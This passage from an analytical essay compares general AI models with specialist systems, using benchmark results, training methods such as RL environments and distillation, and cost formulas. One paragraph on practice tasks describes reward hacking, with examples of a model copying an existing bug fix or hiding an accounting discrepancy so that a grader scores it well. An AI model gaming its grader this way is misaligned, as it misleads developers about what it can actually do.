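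Two protein tasks account for nearly half of that gap. On the fluorescence task, the specialist scored 2.57 and Intern-S1-Pro 78.14, so something probably went wrong in the specialist's training. Without the two protein tasks, Intern-S1-Pro averages 50.0 and the specialist 42.2. The specialist won four of the 21 tasks, including an RNA classification task by almost 29 points. The developers credit their model's greater size and stronger general reasoning, but the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

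On the same biological test, GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.0, though their developers had probably not trained them on much data of this kind. The small specialist beat these leading general models by at least 27 points, and a large, broad model that learned from the specialist's data beat the specialist by another 13. The specialised data helped a great deal, but the larger, broader model made better use of it.

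Intern-S1-Pro's lead shrinks or disappears on tests that are less like its training tasks. In the developers' own results, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0 on questions about microscope images, against 63.3 for Intern-S1-Pro. On Han and colleagues' questions, the slightly newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45.2 per cent, nearly three times Intern-S1-Pro's score. A laboratory that has a million sequences to classify could reasonably choose a different model from one that wants help interpreting a new experiment.

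### Where specialists may still lead

Purpose-built specialists are most likely to keep a lasting lead in protein structure prediction, weather forecasting and board games. Researchers rarely test general language models against the best systems in these fields, so the case for specialists rests mainly on their own results, which are weaker evidence than a recent direct comparison would be.

DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in 2024. Earlier versions concentrated on proteins, but this one also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold's best-known serious rivals are also networks designed for molecular structure. There is no well-known case of a general language model matching them unaided.

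Among AlphaFold 2's challengers, Meta's ESMFold has come closest to the general-first approach. Meta first trained a network to fill in missing letters in millions of protein sequences, much as a language model learns from text, and then trained it to predict structures. ESMFold was much faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate overall. Its initial training was broad by the standards of biology, but it covered only proteins.

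In weather forecasting, DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) learned from about four decades of records to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, a step it repeats to produce a ten-day forecast. It beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90 per cent of the measures its developers tested. The European weather centre has run an AI system of its own since 2025. Some developers in this field have also adopted a small-scale version of the general-first path. Microsoft, for example, trained its Aurora model on a wide mixture of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it for jobs such as predicting air pollution and ocean waves.

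The specialist chess program Stockfish combines a small neural network with a search through millions of positions a second. In August 2025, general language models played a knockout chess tournament on Kaggle, Google's data science site, and one of the finalists repeatedly blundered pieces. General models have improved a great deal since then, so the tournament is poor evidence of their present strength, but they would have needed to improve enormously to compete with Stockfish. The strongest Go programs are also specialists, and use methods much like AlphaZero's.

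It is less clear which approach works better in medical image segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or tumour in a scan. For years the standard approach has been nnU-Net, which automatically configures and trains a new network for each dataset. Like DeepMind's Atari work, it is a general method that produces specialists. General segmentation models such as Meta's Segment Anything learned from ordinary photographs, and researchers have since adapted them to scans.

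In *Super-Generalist*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the detailed outlines used to train segmentation specialists could improve a broader medical model. They scored models on diagnosis from CT scans, not on outlining, using AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen scan with a disease a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Across 54 diseases, the best model trained only on scans and radiologists' reports averaged 84.9 per cent. Existing methods that the researchers modified to also use the outlines averaged 85.8 to 86.7 per cent, and their own combined model averaged 90.1 per cent. They report that it also beat specialist models on several tumour tests.

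Unusually, the combined model learned to outline organs and tumours before it learned from the broader set of reports. The "general" models in this comparison were general only within medical imaging, so the study shows the value of combining broad and detailed training in one field but has little bearing on whether a model such as Gemini could do the job.

The main results for which scores are available are as follows.

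| Domain | General and specialist systems | Scores (general first) | Kind of specialist | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | GPT-4 and BloombergGPT | GPT-4 ahead on most shared tests | Purpose-built, with half general text | GPT-4 was probably much larger |
| Clinical text | 95 models in *BRIDGE* | Best medical model came 14th | Adapted | Models differed in size and age |
| Gastroenterology | General models and GastroGPT | 5.6 to 7.8, and 8.3 out of 10 | Adapted | Developers tested their own model |
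| Programming, IOI 2024 | o3 and o1-ioi | 395.6 and 213 out of 600 | Adapted | o3 had more training and newer data |
| Programming, IOI 2025, one attempt | GLM-5.2 and the specialist it taught | 66.0% and 59.4% | Adapted | Different base models |
| Olympiad mathematics | Gemini (2025) and DeepMind's dedicated systems (2024) | 35 and 28 out of 42 | Partly adapted | Different years and problems |
| Laboratory evidence | 24 general and 4 science models | 37.3% and 25.0% | Adapted | Size and training; one specialist family |
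| Biological sequences | Intern-S1-Pro and Biology-Instruction | 52.5 and 39.2 | Adapted | Intern-S1-Pro was much larger |
| Biological sequences | Gemini 3 Pro and Biology-Instruction | 12.0 and 39.2 | Adapted | Gemini probably lacked similar training data |
| CT diagnosis | Best broad medical model and the combined model | 84.9% and 90.1% | Combined | Different designs |

### Why some specialists last longer

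One hypothesis is that specialist models last longest where the inputs are not text, data are plentiful and the objective is exact. Weather forecasting fits very well because the inputs are grids of numbers, the records cover decades, and the next day's measurements show exactly how wrong a forecast was. Protein structure prediction, with its decades of measured examples, also fits fairly well.

An exact objective isn't enough by itself to give specialists an advantage. Programming contests and olympiad mathematics have exact objectives and plenty of past problems, yet general models overtook the dedicated systems of 2024 within about a year. An exact objective can even work against specialists, because developers of general models can use it as an automatic score for reinforcement learning. Tasks involving images don't necessarily favour specialists either, since general models led on Han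 and colleagues' laboratory questions. However, those questions covered many kinds of evidence, and no specialist had a large supply of similar examples to learn from.

Chess doesn't fit the part of the hypothesis about text. People have recorded millions of games in a notation that any language model can read, yet Stockfish still seems to be far ahead. Chess may differ from an olympiad problem in how much each move rewards fast, exact calculation. Stockfish can examine millions of positions in the time a language model takes to write a few sentences about one. A better hypothesis might therefore be that specialists last where working through a problem in words is a poor way to solve it, which would also cover weather and protein structure.

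Another, simpler explanation is that general developers have not tried very hard in these fields. A company that sells a general assistant has little reason to train it on large amounts of atmospheric pressure data. Intern-S1-Pro is some evidence for this. Its developers added biological sequences to its training, and it overtook the specialist. They also gave it a dedicated component for reading measurements over time, such as heart signals and animal calls. On one such task it scored 99.5 and the best general model scored 72.5, though most of the general models tested were small or older.

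The two explanations imply different futures for the specialists' lead. If developers of general models haven't tried to match a specialist, its lead could end soon after a large developer decides to include the specialist's data in training. If the obstacle is that general models work in words, more data would help less, and a general model would need new components that do something close to what the specialist does. The cases where specialists still lead are too few and too similar to show which explanation is right. A developer could test this by training a large general model and a purpose-built one on the same weather records, with equal computing power devoted to the weather, and comparing their forecasts.

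### General models that use specialists as tools

A general agent can be useful to a biologist even if it can't predict protein structures itself. It can run AlphaFold, read the result and suggest an experiment. The same agent could beat almost anyone at chess by passing each position to Stockfish.

A general agent that calls AlphaFold combines the two approaches. It still relies on a specialist model that someone had to train on protein structures, but the biologist deals with the general agent, which chooses the tool and interprets the result. This resembles the collection of services Drexler described, accessed through a single interface. Goldfeder and colleagues expected a general system to need specialised parts of its own to match a protein specialist, but an agent that calls AlphaFold gets that specialisation from a separate model.

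Using a tool well is a skill in itself. Han and colleagues let eleven of their models search the web, and ten of them could also run code, but none had specialised scientific tools. All eleven scored higher with these tools, with gains ranging from almost nothing to 8.9 points. The best score rose only from 54.9 to 56.1 per cent. The researchers attributed 708 corrected answers and 250 new mistakes to the tools. In nearly half of those mistakes, the model had mishandled the evidence, for example by trusting a search result over the experimental data in the question.

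An agent with access to AlphaFold could make similar mistakes. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted structure, and an agent that ignored a low score might recommend a drug design based on a shape the protein doesn't have. The quality of the general model therefore still matters, even when it has access to an excellent specialist model.

Sometimes a general model writes its own tool, as o3 did when it wrote simple programs to check its faster ones. If a general model wrote a chess engine from scratch and used it to win, the credit would belong to the general-first path, but if it downloaded Stockfish, most of the credit for the moves would belong to the people who built that specialist system. It helps to ask whether the agent could still have done the job if nobody had built the specialist. An AI accountant that reads contracts, writes to clients and sends suspicious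 payments to a purpose-built fraud detector could still do most of its work, but possibly not the fraud detection.

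## How leading general models are trained now

General models win many direct comparisons, but developers now give them extensive practice at particular jobs after pretraining. A model may be good at filling in spreadsheets because its pretraining was broad, or because its developer built hundreds of spreadsheet exercises for it. If the exercises account for most of the skill, today's models are partly evidence for training on each task, with all the tasks sharing one network. The models should then do much worse at jobs for which nobody has built exercises.

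### Three stages of training

The most detailed public accounts come from developers who release their models openly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes pretraining on more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The text covers a broad range of sources, including web pages, scientific papers and other long documents, but mathematics and code are core components. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier DeepSeek model was pretrained on so much mathematics and code that its data already included a lot of step-by-step reasoning before anyone trained the model to reason.

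In mid-training, the model continues to predict the next token, but developers choose the data to build particular abilities. DeepSeek trained V4 on records of agents at work during this stage to improve its programming.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. An RL environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the actions a model can take in it. Each task has an instruction and a grader, usually a program, that scores the result. For example, the instruction might be to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the model's table with a correct one.

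*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives unusually exact numbers for this stage. DeepSeek trained the model on 50,275 web-search tasks, 24,667 software repairs, 5,908 problems to solve by running code, and 4,417 general tasks in 1,827 environments that an AI agent had built. In one general task, the model must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a hotel or restaurant, and the restaurant budget for the second day depends on the price of that night's hotel. Such a plan is hard to find but easy for a program to check. Reinforcement learning used more than 10 per cent as much compute as pretraining.

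These tasks would be useless to a network without pretraining. The learning method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces what the better ones did, so the network learns nothing if every attempt fails. An untrained network that presses random buttons will score some points in many Atari games, but it would practically never repair a program by writing random characters. Practice may explain much of what current models do well, but it works only because the models were pretrained first.

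### The market for practice tasks

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, which Epoch AI published around the start of 2026. They describe a growing industry that includes specialised start-ups, older data-labelling companies and the laboratories' own teams. The research firm SemiAnalysis says laboratories outsource much of the work of building environments because copying existing websites takes a lot of routine software engineering, which can be slow for them.

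A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. Most individual tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, although a very complex software task can cost $20,000. A laboratory that wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

Training a model on a task can cost more than building the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts a task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. Those attempts cost $480 in total, or $2,400 if the task is used in five training runs. The five runs are an assumption, and Mechanize has a commercial interest in persuading laboratories to pay for better tasks, but the calculation explains why a laboratory might not want the cheapest task available.

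In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks. Computing still costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

Mathematics and programming tasks came first, but by the time of the interviews, demand was growing for office tasks such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. Buyers also cared about whether training on one task improved performance on others. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities, and a researcher wanted tasks that draw on common skills.

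A good task should be difficult but not impossible for the model. Several interviewees wanted models to succeed in at least 2 to 3 per cent of attempts. At a 2 per cent success rate, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 73 per cent chance of including at least one success.

The grader also has to resist "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a software bug might look up a later version of the program that already contains the fix. An accounting environment that checked only whether the books balance would reward a model for hiding the difference in a miscellaneous account. Developers have to find and close such loopholes in each new kind of work, so adding jobs one at a time is slow.

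### Patel's dilemma

In December 2025, Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this effort is hard to reconcile with the belief that human-like AI is near. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers are building skills into models in advance, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel.
2. Either models will soon learn on the job as people do, or they won't.
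3. If they will, building in all these skills is pointless.
4. If they won't, human-like AI is not near.

People don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might need. Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model for this would be easy. Patel thinks this missed the point, because someone would have to build a training procedure for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task. Human workers are valuable because they can learn such things from an explanation or from experience.

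He also cites Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, on the billions of dollars that developers spend on experts who write questions and example answers. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Grilo, 2026) reproduces a longer passage in which Millidge compares this with earlier expert systems, where experts helped to program their thinking directly. Now they supply many examples of their thinking for a model to imitate. Millidge says this moved him slightly towards expecting advanced AI later.

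One reply is that enough varied practice may teach general skills, so developers aren't building in skills one by one. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI's o3 became good at working out where a photograph was taken, although SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. While developing V3.2, DeepSeek took a version of the model that had not yet had reinforcement learning and trained it only on the general tasks that its agent had built. The model improved substantially on three tests of tool use whose tools and environments had not appeared in its training. A related model that had practised only search and programming did not improve on these tests.

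This experiment partly supports both sides. Practice in invented environments carried over to unfamiliar ones, but practice in search and programming did not carry over to tool use in general. The tasks in the invented environments were more varied than the search and programming tasks, but they were also more like the tests, since both required the model to call unfamiliar tools. We therefore can't tell from DeepSeek's result whether variety or resemblance to the tests explains the difference, and the experiments by Huan and Cheng are similarly ambiguous.

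Another reply is that built-in skills earn money until models can learn on the job. Suppose a laboratory pays $300,000 for a copy of an accounting program, $1 million for 500 tasks and $1.2 million for the computing to train a model on them. If the skill brings in $5 million of profit within a year, the $2.5 million was well spent, even if a better learner makes the tasks obsolete the year after. So the third step of Patel's argument holds only if models can learn on the job before the tasks have paid for themselves.

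Patel considers the argument that teaching a skill once in training is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underrate how much of most jobs depends on the particular company. He is probably right, which is a good reason to expect built-in skills to automate fewer jobs than their developers hope, though it doesn't show that the skills are a bad investment.

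A third reply is that developers need only build a good AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn on the job. OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, according to SemiAnalysis. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. His doubt is serious, but engineers often build machines with abilities they lack themselves. Patel adds that a laboratory with this plan wouldn't need to teach its models to make slides. It might still want to, because income from customers who pay for slides helps fund the research.

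The dilemma also allows only two cases, that models will soon learn on the job or that they won't, but Patel himself expects this ability to improve gradually. He thought AI labs would probably release some form of it in 2026, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. A model that could learn a little on the job might benefit greatly from built-in skills, just as a trainee who already knows spreadsheets will learn a firm's accounting system sooner. His argument is strongest against people who expect human-level learning within a year or two and also expect most progress until then to come from adding more practice tasks.

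Two kinds of evidence could help show whether practice teaches models something general or only separate skills. A developer could train several models on the same number of practice tasks, spread over more kinds of work each time, and test each model on software that none of them had used. If scores rose with variety, and the added kinds of work were no more similar to the test, practice would be teaching something general. Developers could also measure how many tasks a model needs to master a new program. If each generation needs far fewer than the last, models are becoming better learners, but if the number stays in the hundreds, developers are still teaching skills one at a time.

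The best test of whether an agent learns on the job would be to have it work in a firm for three months, then compare it with a fresh copy that has only the firm's written instructions. Laboratories' spending on training environments is weaker evidence. Patel takes it as a sign that they expect models to keep generalising poorly, but a laboratory that expected generalisation to improve might spend the same amount to earn money sooner.

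Patel relays Millidge's suggestion that, if agents could learn on the job, many of them might learn different jobs while a developer regularly distilled what they learned into one shared model. The longer version of the essay, which Grilo reproduces, adds that the returns would probably diminish, since the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the millionth very little. Developers already do something similar before they release a model, distilling specialists they train themselves.

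### Several specialists, one final model

DeepSeek trained V3.2 in four steps:

1. It pretrained one base model.
2. It made specialists from copies of that model, including one for each of six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent work, software engineering by agents, and web search by agents. Each specialist went through large-scale reinforcement learning in its own domain.
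3. It had the specialists write answers in their domains and trained a single model on them. Models trained this way did only slightly worse than the specialists.
4. It gave the single model further reinforcement learning on all the domains together, which closed the gap.

For V4, DeepSeek replaced the last step with "on-policy distillation" from more than ten specialist teachers. The student model writes its own answer to a question, and the teacher for that subject calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token at each point. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The quantity it reduces is

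Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢ* · KL(*student* ‖ *teacherᵢ*),

where *wᵢ* is the weight that developers give to each teacher, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the next word in an answer must be "travel" or "stationery". The student gives each a probability of 50 per cent, and the accounting teacher gives them 90 and 10 per cent. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

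Having the student write the answers lets it learn from its own mistakes. A student that only imitates the teacher's answers gets no guidance once it has gone wrong. If it misreads the date on an invoice, for example, perfect answers won't teach it what to do next. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that this lack of guidance matters most for a model that has to work in every domain.

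The method has spread quickly. The Solar developers combined twelve specialists in areas ranging from mathematics to safety, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes doing the same with seven. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes using five and warns that other ways of combining specialists often produce a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain makes another worse.

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese video company Kuaishou and several universities, measures how much of the specialists' skill survives when they are combined. The researchers continued pretraining a general model from Alibaba's Qwen series, made six specialists from the result, and combined them into one model.

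| Average score | Qwen model | After continued pretraining | Specialist in each domain | Final combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 70.3 | 71.7 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Perception | 56.4 | 59.3 | 61.6 | 62.9 |
| Business tasks for agents | 54.0 | 72.9 | 74.6 | 74.3 |
| Understanding of the business | 71.7 | 76.9 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| General reasoning | 77.1 | 75.3 | 79.2 | 78.9 |
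| Reasoning in the company's domain | 39.4 | 64.5 | 69.6 | 68.8 |
| Average | 61.5 | 70.1 | 73.7 | 73.6 |

The combined model kept 97.0 per cent of the specialists' average gain, compared with 79.8 per cent for the best earlier method. That is a difference of only 0.6 points, because the specialists had gained just 3.6 points. Continued pretraining had already added 8.6 points. Most of that gain came from the two kinds of test closest to the company's own work, which suggests that the added training material also resembled that work. Four of the six groups of tests are internal to the company, so outsiders can't check how closely they match the training.

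Combining specialists is harder when training has changed them a lot. One simple method is to average their parameters, and *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites earlier work in which merging parameters recovered most of the specialists' gains. In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, averaging recovered only 24.1 per cent of the gains. They attribute the difference to how far their specialists had moved from the shared starting model, since specialists in most earlier studies had stayed close to it. They still used averaging, but only to give a better starting point to the student model that the specialists would teach. They then chose questions that a specialist could answer and the student couldn't, gave every teacher equal weight, and used a frozen copy of the student as an extra teacher to protect what it already knew.

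Developers could also skip the specialists and train one model on every domain together, which *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists as an alternative to distillation. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, R and P (2026) compared joint training with merging on a small model that answers multiple-choice questions. Averaging four specialists' parameters kept 52 per cent of their gains, while two models trained on all the data together outperformed the specialists, achieving 116 and 120 per cent of those gains. Khan and colleagues used synthetic data and don't claim that the result holds for larger models.

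DeepSeek's evidence on joint training is mixed. The V3.2 report says that reinforcement learning on all the domains together balanced them well, while the V4 report says that distillation avoids the performance loss that such training often causes.

These specialists are all adapted from a pretrained general model, so the method's success is evidence for the general-first path. It also shows that one network can hold the skills of a dozen specialists with little loss. But the method gives some support to separate training too, because several leading developers find it worthwhile to train on one domain at a time before combining the results. They would have little reason to do this if practice in one domain reliably improved all the others.

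### Whether the "experts" inside a model are specialists

Many leading models use a design called "mixture of experts", in which each expert is a small network within one layer of the model and can't answer a question by itself. These experts are different from the specialist teachers described above, which are complete models. Distillation adjusts the student as a whole rather than installing the teacher inside it.

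An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called a router scores each expert for the current token and turns the scores into probabilities. It sends the token to the few experts with the highest probabilities, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts and uses six of them for each token, plus one shared expert that handles every token. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, about 3 per cent, for each token, so it can store a great deal without needing too much computation to run.

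Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. Developers train the router and the experts together, and usually also train the router to spread the work evenly. Researchers therefore have to test whether the experts come to match subjects that people would recognise, and they disagree about the answer.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that experts mostly don't match subjects. They used a tool that breaks a network's activity into recognisable features to find the 20 that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. They then sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert handled one subject, its features should fall into one group, while 20 randomly chosen features would fall into about 17. The average was 11.3 groups per expert in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, another open model.

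The experts were much more scattered than their name implies, though less scattered than they would be by chance. The test may be a little too strict, since a subject as broad as medicine could cover several of the 50 groups.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for the scatter. First, unrelated topics rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both tax law and bird names with little risk of confusing them. Second, the router is under pressure to spread work evenly, and a batch of training text may cover only a few subjects, so it may have to divide each subject among several experts to use them all.

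Other researchers have found experts that do resemble subject specialists. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) reports that in a model that processes images and text, some experts were especially active on medical data, others on mathematics and others on satellite and aerial images. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes most experts as performing narrow, precise functions, often within one domain. For example, one expert in OLMoE processes patent and legal citations. The study also found that early layers tend to process the forms of words, while experts that resemble subject specialists appear mostly in the middle and late layers.

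How far different subjects use different experts also depends on the model. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *DBES* on a scale from 0, where a subject uses the same experts as the others in the same proportions, to 1, where it shares none. Medical questions scored 0.58 in a large Qwen model and 0.31 in DeepSeek-R1. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that some of the sharing comes from common tokens that appear in every subject. Even for these tokens, the choice of expert depends partly on the subject.

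Goldfeder and colleagues' appeal to routing gives no reason to train a separate model for each task. Even an expert that handled only medicine would rely on the model's other layers, which process text on every subject.

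## What each path costs

A general model usually costs far more to train than a specialist, but its developer can spread that cost over every task the model is used for. Matthew Barnett illustrated this in 2023 with invented figures. Suppose training a system for a single task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving cars, costs $1 trillion, while a general system costs $999 billion to build and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. For one task, both paths cost $1 trillion. For ten tasks, separate training costs $10 trillion, while the general system costs $1.009 trillion.

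Barnett read Drexler's report as describing a world in which developers train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy. He thought this might have made sense when training was cheap, as it mostly was in 2018, but not once good performance required around 10^25 arithmetic operations.

The same reasoning works for other figures. Let *F* be the shared cost of the general model, *a* the cost of adapting it to one task, *c* the cost of training a separate system for one task, and *N* the number of tasks. Separate training costs *Nc* and sharing costs *F* + *Na*, so sharing is cheaper when

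*N* > *F* / (*c* − *a*).

In Barnett's example, the right-hand side is 999/(1,000 − 1) = 1, so the two paths cost the same for one task, and sharing a general model costs less from the second task onwards. If adapting the general model cost as much as training a separate one, sharing would never cost less.

### Adding the cost of each use

Large general models also cost more to run, which was Barnett's main reason to expect any specialised AI. An owner who has adapted a general model will want to compress it as far as the job allows. Barnett thought a translation model could probably shrink a lot, while a model doing a chief executive's job might need all its generality.

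Let *g* be the cost of each use of the general model and *s* the cost of each use of a purpose-built specialist. If both do the job equally well, the specialist is cheaper overall when the number of uses exceeds

(*c* − *a* − *F*/*N*) / (*g* − *s*).

The top line is the extra cost of building the specialist, and the bottom line is what it saves each time someone uses it.

The figures in this example are invented. A general model costs $1 billion to train and serves 1,000 tasks, so each task's share is $1 million. Adapting it to one task costs another $0.1 million, while training a specialist from scratch costs $20 million. Each use costs 1 cent with the general model and 0.1 cents with the specialist. The specialist therefore costs $18.9 million more upfront but saves 0.9 cents per use, so it breaks even after 2.1 billion uses. A payments company processing ten million invoices a month would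 take seventeen and a half years to reach that number.

The company could also distil a small model from the general one. If this costs $0.5 million and the small model also runs at 0.1 cents per use, the company recovers that cost after about 56 million uses, which takes less than six months. The total costs, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Uses | Adapted general model | Distilled small model | Purpose-built specialist |
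|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20.0 |
| 100 million | 2.1 | 1.7 | 20.1 |
| 1 billion | 11.1 | 2.6 | 21.0 |
| 10 billion | 101.1 | 11.6 | 30.0 |

On these figures, the purpose-built specialist never recovers its extra cost, because it cost $18.4 million more to make than the distilled model and costs the same to run. To be worth building, it would have to do the job better or cost less to run. At 0.05 cents per use, it would recover the difference after about 37 billion uses. But distillation needs a teacher that can already do the job, so nobody could distil a rival to Stockfish from a language model that plays chess badly.

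A firm that rents a general model should leave *F*/*N* out of the formula, because the developer already recovers its training costs through the price. If the developer charges 3 cents for a use that costs it 1 cent, the firm breaks even at $19.9 million divided by 2.9 cents, or about 686 million uses. Subtracting the $1 million share of training as well would count that cost twice and give 652 million. The error is small because 1,000 tasks share the training cost. If only 100 did, the result would fall to 341 million. At a billion uses, the markup also makes it cheaper for the firm to train its own specialist, even though the two companies together would spend less if the firm used the general model.

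*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rule for computing power. The researchers trained teacher and student models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted an equation that predicts a student's error from its size, its training data and its teacher's error. They counted the computation needed to train the student, run the teacher and, where necessary, train the teacher. Training directly on text is better if a developer wants only one small model and has no teacher. If the teacher already exists or will have other uses, distillation can give a better model for the same computation, up to a limit that rises with the student's size, after which direct training catches up. All the models were trained on general English web text, so the experiments compare ways of making small general models. The reasoning about sharing the computation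 spent on a teacher also applies to an invoice model, but the exact limits may not.

### Small models inside agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper by NVIDIA researchers, argues that most of an agent's requests to its language model are narrow and repetitive. An agent may need its model to extract a date or call a tool in one fixed format thousands of times a day. The paper recommends small models (in 2025, most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters) for such work and large ones for open-ended reasoning and conversation. It estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

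The paper also describes how to switch from a large model to small ones. The agent's owner records its requests and the answers, removes sensitive data, groups similar requests, and fine-tunes a small model for each group. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough, and the fine-tuning takes a few hours on graphics processors. The small models can also be trained to imitate the large model's answers.

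Each of these small models starts out as a pretrained language model, so the proposal belongs to the general-first path. Lower running costs do little to help purpose-built specialists, because nearly all the difficulty comes from the $20 million it costs to build one. The example above already assumed a tenfold saving on each use, and even a specialist that cost nothing to run would break even after 1.89 billion uses instead of 2.1 billion.

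The researchers acknowledge one serious objection. A company that rents out a general model can keep its machines busy with requests of every kind, while a firm's invoice model may sit idle all night. Suppose each use costs 0.1 cents when the machine is fully occupied, and the machine costs the same to run when it is idle. At 10 per cent occupancy each use costs 1 cent, which wipes out the saving. The firm also has to pay staff. The researchers think better scheduling software and falling set-up costs may solve this, but they concede that "the jury is still out". Their evidence comes from benchmarks and prices, so it can't show how much firms would actually save.

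The formulas also assume equal quality, an assumption that may matter more than anything else in them. If the small model makes one more mistake per thousand invoices, and each mistake costs $10 to fix, the extra mistakes add an average of 1 cent per invoice, which is more than the 0.9 cents saved.

*Expenditure on Agents* (2026) gives a broader reason to put quality first, arguing that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. A Redwood Research analysis of data on the length of tasks agents can complete also suggests this. It found that the running cost of agents' successful attempts, as a fraction of what a person would charge, had not risen from one leading model to the next. Limiting spending on each task to a thirty-second of the human cost barely slowed the growth in the length of tasks agents could do. If only the general model can do a job,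 a firm will seldom care that a specialist is ten times cheaper per attempt.

Prices also change while a specialist is paying for itself. Epoch AI notes that a developer can spread training costs over many uses but not running costs, though the price of any given level of ability falls rapidly. Suppose a firm has 700 million uses a year and expects its specialist to break even in three years. If the cost of an equally good general model halves every year and the specialist's stays the same, the saving per use falls from 0.9 cents in the first year to 0.4, 0.15 and 0.025 cents in the next three, and in the fifth year the general model is cheaper. The firm saves about $10.3 million in total and never recovers the $18.9 million it spent on the specialist, whereas a distilled model would have paid for itself in the first month.

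### A company that adapted an open model

Cursor, which makes programming software, is a well-documented example of specialising a general model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how it started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued the pretraining on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in simulated sessions of its own software.

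Cursor's Composer 2 was competitive with the leading general models of the time. It scored 61.3 on Cursor's own test, which the company built from its engineers' real requests. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives scores of 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4. A later version, Composer 2.5, scored 69.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test of command-line work, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 82.7 per cent. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task.

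Lower running costs were only part of Cursor's motive. The Decoder points out that Cursor depended on models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with both for customers, and that their cheap flat-rate plans left Cursor little room to set its own prices. In the formulas, the rental price Cursor paid included its rivals' training costs and profits.

Cursor's adaptation took a lot of computing compared with the original training, though. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model, but The Decoder reports this as a quarter of the pretraining. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says its own additional training accounted for 85 per cent of the computing, which is between five and six times as much as the base model took. In Barnett's example,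 adaptation takes about a thousandth as much computing as the base model.

Cursor has also announced that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. This could become a purpose-built specialist, but Cursor doesn't say whether the model will be trained mainly on code or, like Kimi, on data of all kinds.

### One large innovation or many small ones

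Barnett concluded from his example that building a general system first would bring automation in one big "lump" of innovation, which he noted was the opposite of what the economist Robin Hanson had predicted. Suppose developers spend $100 billion a year. If they train a separate system for each task, they automate one task every ten years, or two in twenty years. If they build a general system first, they automate nothing for almost ten years and then 100 tasks a year, for a total of 1,001 after twenty years.

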